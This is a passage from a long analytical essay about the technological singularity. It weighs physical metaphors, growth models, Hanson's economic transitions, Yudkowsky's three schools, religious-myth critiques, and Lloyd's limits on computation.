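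Language is a favourable example for the claim that turning points pass unnoticed, since it presumably took many generations to develop. But people do sometimes notice a transition while it is happening. Friedrich Engels, for example, wrote about England's industrial revolution in 1845, when it was still under way.

If the comparison with a horizon holds, it also casts doubt on the announcements of 2025 and 2026. An event horizon surrounds the region from which nothing will ever escape, so its exact position depends on what falls in later, and no local measurement can locate it. Altman's claim that "we are past the event horizon" would then be a guess about what people will be unable to undo.

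The black-hole metaphor also understates how much choice people have. Inside the horizon, every path leads to the centre. Vinge came close to saying the same of technology in 1993, when he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because anyone who gave up automation would lose to somebody who did not. But in the same paper he compared the process to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and said that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions".

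Chalmers allows for more choice than that. He forecasts superintelligence only if there are no "defeaters", which include a decision to prevent the research as well as disasters such as nuclear war. Ord lists restrictions that governments or companies might impose, such as a monthly speed limit on improvements in AI and compulsory pauses when it reaches certain levels of ability. Competition may make such rules hard to agree on and harder to keep, but that depends on how people behave, whereas an astronaut inside a black hole cannot avoid the singularity by behaving differently.

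Some writers would keep the black-hole metaphor but replace "singularity" with "event horizon". According to *The event horizon is near*, a short post about Kurzweil, a singularity is a place where something infinite happens, whereas a horizon is a surface beyond which one can never know anything. To someone falling in, the horizon always seems further down. Wheatley (2022) proposes the same change in the title *Not a Singularity but an Event Horizon*. "Event horizon" fits Kurzweil's forecast better, because nothing in the forecast becomes infinite and the steep part of an exponential curve always seems to lie ahead. It also fits any claim about a point of no return, but it fits Vinge's claim poorly, for the reasons Hossenfelder gave.

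### Infinities as signs of a failed theory

Hossenfelder said that black holes have "nothing, really" to do with the technological singularity. She had come across about 17 definitions of it and thought that none involved a singularity in the mathematical or physical sense. At least one definition does, since Solomonoff's doublings reach an infinite speed after four years. Another reader defended the word on similar grounds, arguing that if better tools speed up the making of still better tools, the equation for progress may give an infinite value at a finite date. Progress cannot become infinite, so the infinity means that the equation has stopped applying, as the equations of general relativity do at the centre of a black hole.

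Hossenfelder replied that a theory of progress that gives an infinite value has left "its regime of applicability", which was the reader's point. She added that she objected to the word, not the idea. She accepted that it might be impossible in practice to predict what an AI will do without something more powerful than the AI, but remarked that nobody can predict people of average intelligence either.

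The astrophysicist Piet Hut goes further, arguing in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017) that predictions of technological singularities are as wrong as predictions of singularities in physics have always been. His example is an early model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. A quick calculation showed that such electrons would lose energy as radiation and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. Because the model treated electrons and nucleus as points, the distance between them would fall to zero and the attraction would become infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that atoms contain singularities, and over several decades they replaced it with quantum theory, which gives no such infinity.

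Hut thinks physicists use the word "singularity" for black holes only as shorthand for an unknown core that a better theory will describe without infinities. Other people have taken the shorthand literally and applied it to other subjects.

This argument refutes any forecast that computers will become infinitely fast, but hardly anyone makes that forecast. Ord is not sure that anybody who models intelligence explosions believes in the infinity, and Kurzweil rejected it. As evidence that people make this mistake, Hut says they extrapolate exponential trends such as Moore's law too far. That may be a mistake too, but it is a different one, because an exponential formula never divides by zero.

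Hut takes infinities as hints that new knowledge is close, which is close to Vinge's statement that the old models must be discarded. But Hut says that infinities give no further information, and this is the strongest part of his case. The failure of a model does not show what will replace it, so a growth curve that runs to infinity is no evidence for any particular future, including a superintelligent one. It does not rule out a remarkable future either. Hossenfelder says that most physicists expect quantum effects to remove the singularity from black holes, and that black holes would still exist without it.

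In Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, the polymer physicist Richard Jones gives an example from his own field. Sam Edwards, who founded this branch of physics, treated polymers, which are long, chain-like molecules, as worms that wiggle on every scale. His equations produce infinities because real chains are made of atoms and cannot wiggle on scales smaller than an atom. Edwards said, "I know there are atoms down there, but I don't care," and his theory works very well on larger scales. Jones sees such infinities as a sign that different physics takes over.

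The example also supports Ord's point that a growth model containing an infinity can still be useful over a limited range. Ord adds that such a model must fit better than equally simple alternatives to count as successful. Evidence for this kind of growth therefore has to come from measurements, and METR found that an exponential fitted its data on AI much better than a hyperbola did.

Jones also objects that a growth model couldn't measure technological progress in general, because he thinks it makes "no sense at all" to imagine one simple number for it. A comment below his essay illustrates the difficulty. Steam turbines have scarcely improved in fifty years, while solar power takes about nine years to double on its measure of improvement. Moore's law has a doubling time of about two years. An overall rate of progress would depend mostly on how much weight each technology received, and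 no fact about the world determines the right weights.

This is a serious problem for Kurzweil, who puts a figure on the progress of a whole century. Theories of an intelligence explosion need a measure of intelligence instead, which is also difficult because, as Ord reports, researchers disagree about what to measure. Most test what a system can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new abilities. Some recent models avoid the question by using the amount of computing an AI system needs to do a given amount of work. This is easier to measure, but Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion of efficiency rather than intelligence.

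Chalmers admits that his argument assumes a measure of intelligence, and he later restates it without one. The restated version needs only some ability that helps a system build successors with more of that ability, and other abilities that improve along with it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devised would be distorted by their human point of view. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion on it would matter. This answers Dennett well but does not fully answer Jones, because the abilities may not improve together. In METR's 2026 tests, some models did well on coding tasks but could not design a useful new test of AI.

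### The trilemma

In 2023 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published a trilemma, an argument that offers an opponent three options and tries to show that all of them are bad. It is aimed at people who believe that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon, and that humanity should act to make it beneficial or at least harmless. The steps are:

1. The concept of a technological singularity is literal, metaphorical or nonsensical.
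2. If it is literal, it refers to a quirk of mathematics that appears in theories but probably never in nature.
3. If it is metaphorical, the data do not show that the hypothesis is true.
4. If it is nonsensical, both beliefs are meaningless.

Whichever option is right, the philosopher who devised the trilemma concludes, researchers should drop the concept and work on real problems.

The case against the literal sense is much like Hut's. One example is water going down a drain. Its speed is roughly c/r, where r is the distance from the centre and c is a constant that depends on how fast the water was turning at the start. At the centre r is zero, so the formula gives an infinite speed, faster than light, which water in a real drain never reaches.

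But the formula is useful everywhere else. Water one centimetre from the centre moves about ten times as fast as water ten centimetres away. Chalmers interprets the technological singularity similarly. If speed and intelligence passed every finite level within four years, he writes, the process "would truly deserve the name". The laws of physics rule that out, but he thinks human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits. Machines might still go far beyond it in a short time, which he considers similar enough to a singularity to justify the name.

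The philosopher behind the trilemma replies to Chalmers that a literal singularity will never happen and that anything less is a metaphor. This is a fair point about words, but it does little to weaken Chalmers's position, because nothing he cares about depends on the infinity. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse, which is an enormous but finite gap.

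The philosopher attacks the metaphorical sense by disputing the Argument from Acceleration. According to this argument, technological progress has long been accelerating and will probably keep accelerating for several more decades, and if it does, it will transform people's bodies, minds and societies. Following Modis, the philosopher objects that the data fit a logistic curve just as well as an exponential one.

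Another objection, the slowdown hypothesis, is specific to AI. Researchers measure the distance between AI and general intelligence using a list of abilities, but nobody knows the complete list. Each ability they add needs its own research and may interact with the others, so the remaining distance can turn out to be longer than it looked. That is a good reason to distrust predictions that general intelligence will arrive soon. But the hypothesis also includes the claim that progress is already slowing down, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled within a year.

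Even if progress eventually levels off, a transformation could still happen, because the Argument from Acceleration needs only a few more decades of growth. Human population growth, for example, slowed long before the date at which von Foerster's formula gives an infinite population, but farming and industry had already remade the world. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* puts the population at about 4 million when farming began. It is now more than 8 billion, about two thousand times as large.

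The important question is how high growth goes before it stops, and Ord describes several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict everything. Far below that level, progress might stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. It might also stall early because of some limitation in the AI that started the process. A logistic curve could level off just above today's systems, which would mean no singularity in any interesting sense, or far above the human level, which would allow everything Chalmers describes.

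A larger gap in the trilemma is that Good's argument, which the philosopher classes under the literal sense, does not depend on trend curves, and neither does Chalmers's version of it. Yet the philosopher finds it hard to imagine an equally influential argument that could replace the Argument from Acceleration. Chalmers argues that there will be AI as intelligent as people, then AI more intelligent than any person, and then superintelligence. His main reason for the first step is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He allows centuries for this. A critic who rejects the argument has to say which step fails and why.

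The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that each generation of machines might bring a smaller improvement than the last. If every gain is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, however many generations there are. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes a minimum gain at every step, which rules out such a series. This makes the argument valid but leaves open whether the assumption is true. Even shrinking gains could lead to superintelligence if the first few were large enough.

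The remaining option is that the concept is nonsense. If it were, the beliefs that rely on it would be meaningless, but the trilemma gives little independent reason to think so. The philosopher says that the metaphorical version is probably false, and a claim must mean something to be false. Thorstad criticizes the singularity hypothesis without calling it nonsense. He states it as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, then argues that it relies on implausible assumptions about growth.

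The philosopher also accepts that machines might surpass human intelligence and that people can plan for the effects of AI without speaking of a singularity. So dropping the word would not answer the main questions, though it might make them clearer.

### A singularity as a break in trend

In his 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, Robin Hanson defines a singularity without the black-hole metaphor, as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" followed by uneven and extremely rapid change. He thinks there have been at least two. For about two million years, while people lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers doubled roughly every 250,000 years. The invention of farming made growth some 250 times faster, with the population doubling about every 900 years. The Industrial Revolution made growth about 60 times faster again, and world output has come to double about every 15 years.

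Hanson suggests that machines able to do most mental work as well as people could cause another such jump. An increase in the growth rate of 60 to 250 times would shorten the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three months and three weeks. (The article says between a month and a week, which does not follow from its own figures.)

Jones and Hanson agree about what happened in the Industrial Revolution and disagree only about whether to call it a singularity. In his essay on singularities, Jones argues that it was not one, because the rate of change rose to a higher level and then settled there, whereas a mathematical singularity requires a rate that keeps rising.

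The philosopher behind the trilemma compares Hanson to Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice that "glory" means "a nice knockdown argument" because he chose that meaning. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Hanson defines his term at the start, whereas Humpty Dumpty explains his only when Alice asks. Anyone can also test Hanson's definition against figures for world output. But he may not need the word "singularity", since "a break in trend" would describe his idea without misleading anyone. His singularities involve no infinity and no failure of prediction, and he forecasts the wages, rents and even the body size of robot workers.

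The evidence for it is also thin, whatever it is called. Two transitions, farming and industry, are very few to generalise from, and estimates of population and output thousands of years ago are rough. Hanson was less certain than his published article suggests. The article says he expects a discontinuity more dramatic than those two, but his last draft said only that there may be one as dramatic.

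### Three schools and a vague word

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues instead that the confusion arises because people use "singularity" for three theories, each of which has a modest form and a strong one.

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive |
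| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what happens after such minds exist |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits |

The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. The strong event-horizon claim is that such a forecast is impossible. The strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that the forecast greatly underestimates progress, because the machines would improve chips much faster than human engineers did. A theory that combines the strong claims therefore cannot be true.

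That is a serious charge against careless advocates, but it does not make the concept meaningless, because claims can contradict one another only if each means something. It does mean that evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for another. For example, the steady trend in METR's time horizons supports the accelerating-change school and, if anything, counts against the strong event-horizon claim.

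Yudkowsky also thinks that a definition does not make a theory. An old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of futurists, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asks what makes this moment interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow from it. Hanson's definition does better by this test because it comes with an argument from past transitions and a forecast.

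Hanson complained about the same confusion on the Extropians email list in September 1998. Many people saw "big fast change coming", he wrote, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He had tried to keep the discussion to Vinge's version, to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that Vinge had only noticed the singularity, not invented it, and that the proper subject was "*Earth's* Singularity", whatever any one person had said about it.

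This argument has some merit, since doctors named many diseases long before they knew the causes and corrected their definitions as they learned more. But those doctors had patients to examine, while nobody in 1998 could point to a singularity. The events that people had in mind could also happen separately. A superhuman mind might appear and change the world only slowly, or technology might advance rapidly without one.

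The word is therefore a problem more because it has several meanings than because any one of them is vague. A vague term can still be useful. No exact moment separates childhood from adulthood, but a toddler is clearly a child. "Superintelligence" is vague in this way, but a machine that outdid the best human scientists in every field would clearly count. The loosest sense that Chalmers records, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, is much less useful because it would fit most of the past two centuries.

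Whether the announcements of 2025 and 2026 were true depends on which meaning is used. The singularity may well have begun by Clark's definition, but it has not by Hanson's. Even at the slow end of Hanson's range, the world economy would double every three months and so grow sixteenfold in a year.

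## The objection that the singularity is a myth

Some critics focus on why the singularity appeals to people more than on what the word means. They argue that the idea attracts followers because it has the form of a story Western audiences have known for two thousand years. In this story, the present world is painful and nearly over, and a sudden break is coming, perhaps within the lifetime of people now alive, after which nobody will have to die. These critics use "myth" to mean a story that gives people a place in history and something to hope for, whether or not it is true.

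The best-known form of the objection is a joke in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), where, according to the SF Encyclopedia, a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe in a Rapture, when Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes MacLeod's phrase as "clearly dismissive and ironic". But enthusiasts used the word too. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, quotes a 1998 glossary that defines the singularity as "The Techno-Rapture".

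### The parallel with the end of the world

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: the writers felt alienated from the world as it was, longed for God to set up a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci finds all three in popular books about robots and AI, above all those of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.

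In these books the body causes the misery, because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Moravec thought the worst thing about death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". The remedy is uploading, or copying the pattern of a person's brain into a computer. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, describes the prediction that uploaded minds will start out in robot bodies and later live without them in a virtual world, making copies of themselves so that they cannot die. They are also supposed to simulate dead people so exactly that the copies count as the people themselves, and eventually to turn the universe into an enormous thinking computer. Moravec and Kurzweil regard all this as inevitable, much as the ancient writers thought that God had determined events in advance.

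Kurzweil's own words make it easy to compare the singularity to religion. He called the work a "spiritual quest" and the singularity humanity's "destiny", and when a film-maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, write that many critics accuse him of leaving science for a kind of religious argument. They count among these critics the philosopher John Gray, who wrote about Kurzweil in the 2011 essay "On the Road to Immortality".

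The parallel is weaker in other places. Krüger notes that the Book of Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil say that nobody can describe the world after the singularity. Christians and Jews have also traditionally held that salvation depends on God's judgement of how a person has lived. The writers Krüger studied offer immortality to everyone alive at the time, so they have no equivalent of the chosen few in MacLeod's joke. Stewart Brand's idea that some people would cross the horizon and leave the rest behind is closer to the Rapture, but he feared that division.

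Geraci uses Japan to show that a different religious background can produce different expectations. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, objects as well as living things can be sacred. When factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for the robots and workers brought flowers. Geraci thinks this helps explain why the Japanese welcome robots into public life without expecting them to end history. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he says the subject needs much more data.

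### The horizon, the frontier and acceleration

Krüger traces three images in the singularity story to older sources. One is the horizon that nobody can see past. Kurzweil wrote that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares this with Anselm of Canterbury, who wrote in the eleventh century that the light in which God lives was too bright for the eye of his soul.

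The frontier is a more American image. Puritan settlers saw it as the edge of the civilised world, and after settlers had taken the land, politicians and scientists applied the word to knowledge. Vannevar Bush, Franklin Roosevelt's science adviser, called his 1945 plan for American research *Science – the Endless Frontier*. The opening words of *Star Trek* called space the "final frontier". Krüger argues that the singularity is the last of these frontiers. In this image, people cannot see across it, but AI will cross it and spread through the universe, and may take people with it. He notes that Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is a century after Bush's report.

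Belief in accelerating progress is also much older than computers. In the eighteenth century Edward Gibbon wrote that progress had been "infinitely slow in the beginning" and then increased "with redoubled velocity". Krüger says this belief gave people reason to support the cause, because the benefits would come in their own lifetimes and anyone who joined in could expect a share. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled. According to Fisher and Severini, he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

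This ancestry is less damaging than it may seem, because Hanson's growth figures show that Gibbon was right about the acceleration, even though Adams was wrong about the infinity. Krüger says he is not judging whether the singularity is technically feasible, but he concludes that it "proves to be a cultural rather than a technological idea". That conclusion does not follow, because an idea can be both cultural and technological.

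### Convenient dates

If people believe in the singularity because they want to be saved, they should tend to expect it shortly before they would otherwise die. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a meeting in Austria that she had found this pattern among her colleagues. Many of the men hoped to upload their brains into computers, and almost all of them, whatever their age, predicted that this would become possible by the time they were about 70.

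Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later studied 257 predictions about when AI would reach human-level general intelligence. The most common answer was 15 to 20 years from the time of the prediction, and experts disagreed with one another as much as non-experts did. Bostrom's explanation, which Krüger quotes, is that two decades is "near enough to be attention-grabbing" but far enough away for some unknown breakthrough to happen first.

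The best-known forecasters do not fit Maes's pattern very well. Kurzweil and Moravec were both born in 1948. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, and he takes about 150 vitamin pills a day to improve his chances of living that long. In their last estimates, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected superhuman AI no earlier than 2050, when Moravec will be over 100. Minsky was born in 1927 and died in 2016. If Moravec and Minsky started from a wish to be rescued, they gave it up as they grew older.

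Armstrong and Sotala's finding is more serious, because it applies to people with no interest in immortality. If people always predict that the event is 20 years away, their forecasts give almost no information about when it will happen. The finding does not show that the event will never happen, and it does not affect forecasts that people can check along the way, such as an extrapolation of METR's time horizons.

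### From a mailing list to a university

Organisations also formed around the story. The Extropians, who gathered around the philosopher Max More in the late 1980s, wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Much of the early argument about the singularity took place on their email list. In 1998 Nick Bostrom, David Pearce and Anders Sandberg founded the World Transhumanist Association, which had similar aims and more European members.

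Yudkowsky then tried to turn the idea into a cause. In his *Singularitarian Principles* of 1999, he insisted that the singularity had nothing to do with religion, but also promised "the true Utopia" and "life without bound, without end". In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring about the singularity sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind, and he turned to making it safe.

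According to Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, the institute was the main force behind the first Singularity Summit in 2006, which two Stanford University programmes co-hosted. The organisers' description, preserved in Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, defined the singularity as an "event horizon" in the predictability of technology. Kurzweil gave the keynote. The other speakers included Bostrom, More, Yudkowsky, the investor Peter Thiel and the novelist Cory Doctorow, who later co-wrote *The Rapture of the Nerds*.

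The Summits, which ran until 2012, were more like scientific conferences than religious gatherings in that they invited critics to speak. Reason (2007) reports that Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, told one of them that neither world output nor life expectancy had been accelerating over the past century. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly talking about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. An Apple II computer cost about $7,800 in 1977, adjusted to 2007 dollars, while a far more capable iMac cost $1,149 in 2007.

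Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found, opened at a NASA research park in California in 2009, with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. It offered a nine-week programme for graduates and a ten-day one for executives, and used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. Geraci reports that more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 graduate places. Krüger points out that it was not strictly a university, because it awarded no degrees and had no research facilities. In his view, it mainly sold marketing and networking.

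Geraci argues more broadly that such beliefs influence what governments and the public expect of technology, whether or not the beliefs are plausible. The US Congress invited Kurzweil to speak while it was considering a nanotechnology research programme, and one of its committees discussed the singularity in a 2007 report. Geraci credits Kurzweil and others with persuading Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, but the invitation alone does not show that they did so.

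Engineers seem to have taken less notice. Geraci found that 30 per cent of the robotics enthusiasts who answered his survey had read at least one book of this kind. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Computer scientists may have been keener. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, complained in 2010 that books about the singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in an evangelical bookshop.

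### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Lanier's main objection is political. He argues that people design technology, pay for it and decide how to use it, so it does not create itself. If people come to think technology has a will of its own, they stop asking who made those decisions. He thinks that in practice this takes away their influence, dignity and control over their own lives.

His factual claim still holds, since people direct the research even at Anthropic. If AI one day took over all of that work, the claim would be weaker, but people would still have decided to let it.

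Fisher and Severini examine how forecasts make AI look inevitable. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think this is certain, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about dates and relied on surveys of experts instead. But Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had absorbed the same arguments. In one survey, only 31 per cent of those asked replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. If the suspicion is right, an old assumption was made to look like a measurement. It is a reasonable suspicion, though nobody asked the respondents why they held their views.

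Fisher and Severini also criticise Modis. In 2005 he used a logistic curve to predict that internet use would settle at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent and is still rising. They think his confidence in logistic curves needs as much justification as Kurzweil's confidence in exponential ones. They add that historians and social scientists helped to create the problem by refusing to discuss long-term technological change, which left the subject to people outside the universities.

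Fisher and Severini's most important argument is that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because "enough powerful competitors" came to believe that it was. A company or government that thinks such AI is certain to arrive has a strong reason to build it before its rivals do. Vinge had cited this competition as evidence that nobody could stop the singularity. Fisher and Severini draw the opposite conclusion, because people who are less certain have more freedom to choose. They may overestimate how much depends on the belief, since a company that expected only useful and profitable software would also try to beat its competitors, though it would have less reason to take extreme risks.

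*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that beliefs about AI can redirect events before the technology arrives. Jedlička starts from the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. He defines a "social singularity" as a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. At that point "society acts as if the technological threshold were already under way", or treats it as certain to come.

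Protests or delays alone would not meet this definition, because the reaction has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI. It might speed up the work or stop it, and if the work stopped, the forecast of a technological singularity would have been self-defeating. Jedlička also allows that people might ignore the warnings and the singularity might follow anyway.

Jedlička expects conflict because rapid technological change has often caused it. In 1811 and 1812 English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed the power looms that threatened their trade, but they did not stop the power loom. He imagines a future struggle between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the AI industry, and people who have lost their work or independence to it. He sees early signs in hunger strikes against AI companies and in the American screenwriters' demands for limits on the use of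 AI. These protests are much too small to count as a social singularity, and he more or less admits this when he says that current protests cannot halt the spread of AI. He offers no way to predict when a reaction would become large enough, and says that it could take decades.

His argument makes forecasts harder to judge. Von Foerster hoped that his formula, which predicted an infinite population, would persuade people to prevent it, so he would have counted a failed prediction as a success. If governments halted AI research because they feared a singularity, nobody could conclude from its absence that the fear had been foolish. Conversely, heads of AI companies who announce that the singularity has begun may help produce the behaviour that seems to confirm it. Geraci is sceptical of the stronger versions of this idea, and remarks in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books "don't have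 much track record at producing apocalyptic outcomes".

### What a resemblance can show

An idea can resemble a religious one and still be true. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Nuclear war is a real possibility, even though it would be sudden, fiery and possibly final, like many accounts of the end of the world. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) argues that a singularity has already happened, in the form of the Industrial Revolution and the long nineteenth century, and was over by the end of 1918. Technology grew unpredictably, overcame old limits of space and time, and changed how people lived and thought. A largely accurate prediction of these changes in 1750 would have sounded like prophecy.

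Vinge gave another answer in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a talk, where he said that journalists and friends often asked him about the "Rapture of the Nerds". One of the routes he now considered credible was "Digital Gaia", in which networked sensors and processors become part of almost every object. If that resembled any religion, he wrote, it would be animism, the belief that spirits live in ordinary things. He thought there were "religious analogies in all directions" because technology had begun to touch on the deepest questions about the mind. Geraci's account of Japan supports him, since people there fitted robots into a religion that has no apocalypse. Resembling a religion is weak evidence against a predicted outcome if any outcome can be matched with some religion.

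The singularity's resemblance to myth matters when the evidence for it is that many people believe in it. People have a reason to accept a story that promises to cure death, whether or not it is true. The popularity of Kurzweil's books is therefore weak evidence that the singularity will arrive in 2045. But the resemblance doesn't weaken an argument, because the truth of its premises doesn't depend on who likes the conclusion. Good's claim that a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one sets no date and promises neither heaven nor escape from the body.

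Yudkowsky complains that critics attack a meaning of "singularity" that nobody argues for. One example is the science journalist John Horgan, who wrote in 2008 that the singularity was a religious vision and not a scientific one. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan admits that an interview with Yudkowsky that year went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

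The complaint is only partly fair. Moravec and Kurzweil did promise immortality and the return of the dead, and Yudkowsky's *Principles* promised a utopia. But Yudkowsky now argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, which offers believers no comfort. A critic can still call that an apocalypse without a heaven. But the comparison then fits both hopeful and fearful forecasts, and it is difficult to think of a forecast of great change that it would exclude.

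### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was one of the invited sceptics at the 2006 Summit, where he doubted the dates and the promises of immortality. According to *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, he was also troubled that mainstream scientists were not looking for serious arguments against the core idea. In remarks reproduced in *Hofstadter on AI*, he said he was "very glad" that AI still had a very long way to go. He thought Kurzweil's supposedly optimistic vision took a deeply pessimistic view of the human mind.

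By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) gives his reasons, from a podcast interview. He had learned about computers around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and had assumed anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Then programs defeated the best players at chess and Go, and others began to translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. He was especially surprised that a network whose signals travel in only one direction could produce what looked like deep thought. He said some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that humanity might soon be "left in the dust". He found this terrifying and thought about it every day.

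Two years later Horgan asked Hofstadter whether he took the singularity seriously. Hofstadter answered that it was "very possible" and that he was "very frightened" (Horgan 2025, *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*). In about 1993 he had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether intelligent machines would count as humanity's descendants. He later changed the year in the title to 2093, and now wondered whether it should be 2033. In the same interview he said he could not take the idea of God seriously.

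The religious explanation fits Hofstadter badly, because he didn't want the conclusion and resisted it for decades. His alarm does not prove that a singularity is coming. He admitted that his surprise at the one-way networks might only show that he was naive, and he could not say whether "soon" meant five years or twenty. Minsky and Moravec, by contrast, had become more doubtful, but they gave their later estimates in 2013 and 2009, before any of the systems that alarmed Hofstadter in 2023 existed.

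## Whether unlimited computing would leave a lifeless world

Kurzweil and some other believers in the singularity expect intelligence to keep spreading after it, until most of the matter within reach has been turned into computers. Critics see a dead universe full of machinery, but the people who first described this future thought it would be crowded with minds. The two sides often mean different things by "lifeless". The word can describe a world without plants, animals or human bodies, which might still contain a great many minds with feelings, or a world of brilliant machines in which nobody feels anything.

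### Mind children

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) argued that robots would settle space because they are better suited to it than people are. As they ran out of empty territory, they would compete by making better use of the matter they already had, much as engineers made computers smaller and faster. Eventually, all activity would be part of some computation. *The Senses Have No Future*, another of his essays, describes the same pressure on the robots' bodies. Limbs and sense organs become computing elements, and physical activity gives way to "increasingly pure thought".

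He estimated how many minds the solar system could hold. It has about 10⁵⁶ atoms, and he assumed that 100 atoms could store one bit. A human mind takes up less than 10¹⁵ bits, and a body and surroundings perhaps a thousand times more, so a city of a million people needs about 10²⁴ bits. The solar system could then hold 10³⁰ such cities, or a hundred million for every star in the visible universe.

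Moravec thought people could join this world by replacing the failing parts of their brains with electronic ones until nothing of the original was left, "but our thoughts and awareness continue". But they would do badly there. He imagined minds trading their work for memory and computing time, and a human mind that still needed a simulated body would run slowly and use more of both. A person would therefore have good reason to give up the body, then the senses, and then to buy better thinking procedures from the AIs, until what remained was no longer human. Moravec accepted this cheerfully, since the cyberspace would be "teeming with very unhuman disembodied superminds".

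Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, borrowed Moravec's term "mind-children" for intelligent machines. He answered the title's question "Yes, but they will be our children." He saw little point in dividing the future into "us" and "them", because he expected people to turn themselves into machines by replacing worn-out parts one at a time. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. In the last, which he places after a singularity in 2045, the universe "wakes up" as intelligence spreads out from the Earth and saturates the matter and energy around it.

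None of the three calls the result lifeless. Moravec and Kurzweil think that nearly all the matter in the universe is idle now, and that turning it into computers would put it to use for the first time.

### How much a kilogram can compute

Computronium is matter arranged to compute as much as physics allows. The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker believes that two computer scientists, Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli, coined the word. Margolus and Lev Levitin also helped to establish how much computronium could do by proving that a system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/πħ distinct states a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, a very small number from quantum mechanics.

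In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a whole kilogram of matter in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. By Einstein's formula its energy is mc², so the limit is

2mc²/πħ = 2 × (8.99 × 10¹⁶) ÷ (3.14 × 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second

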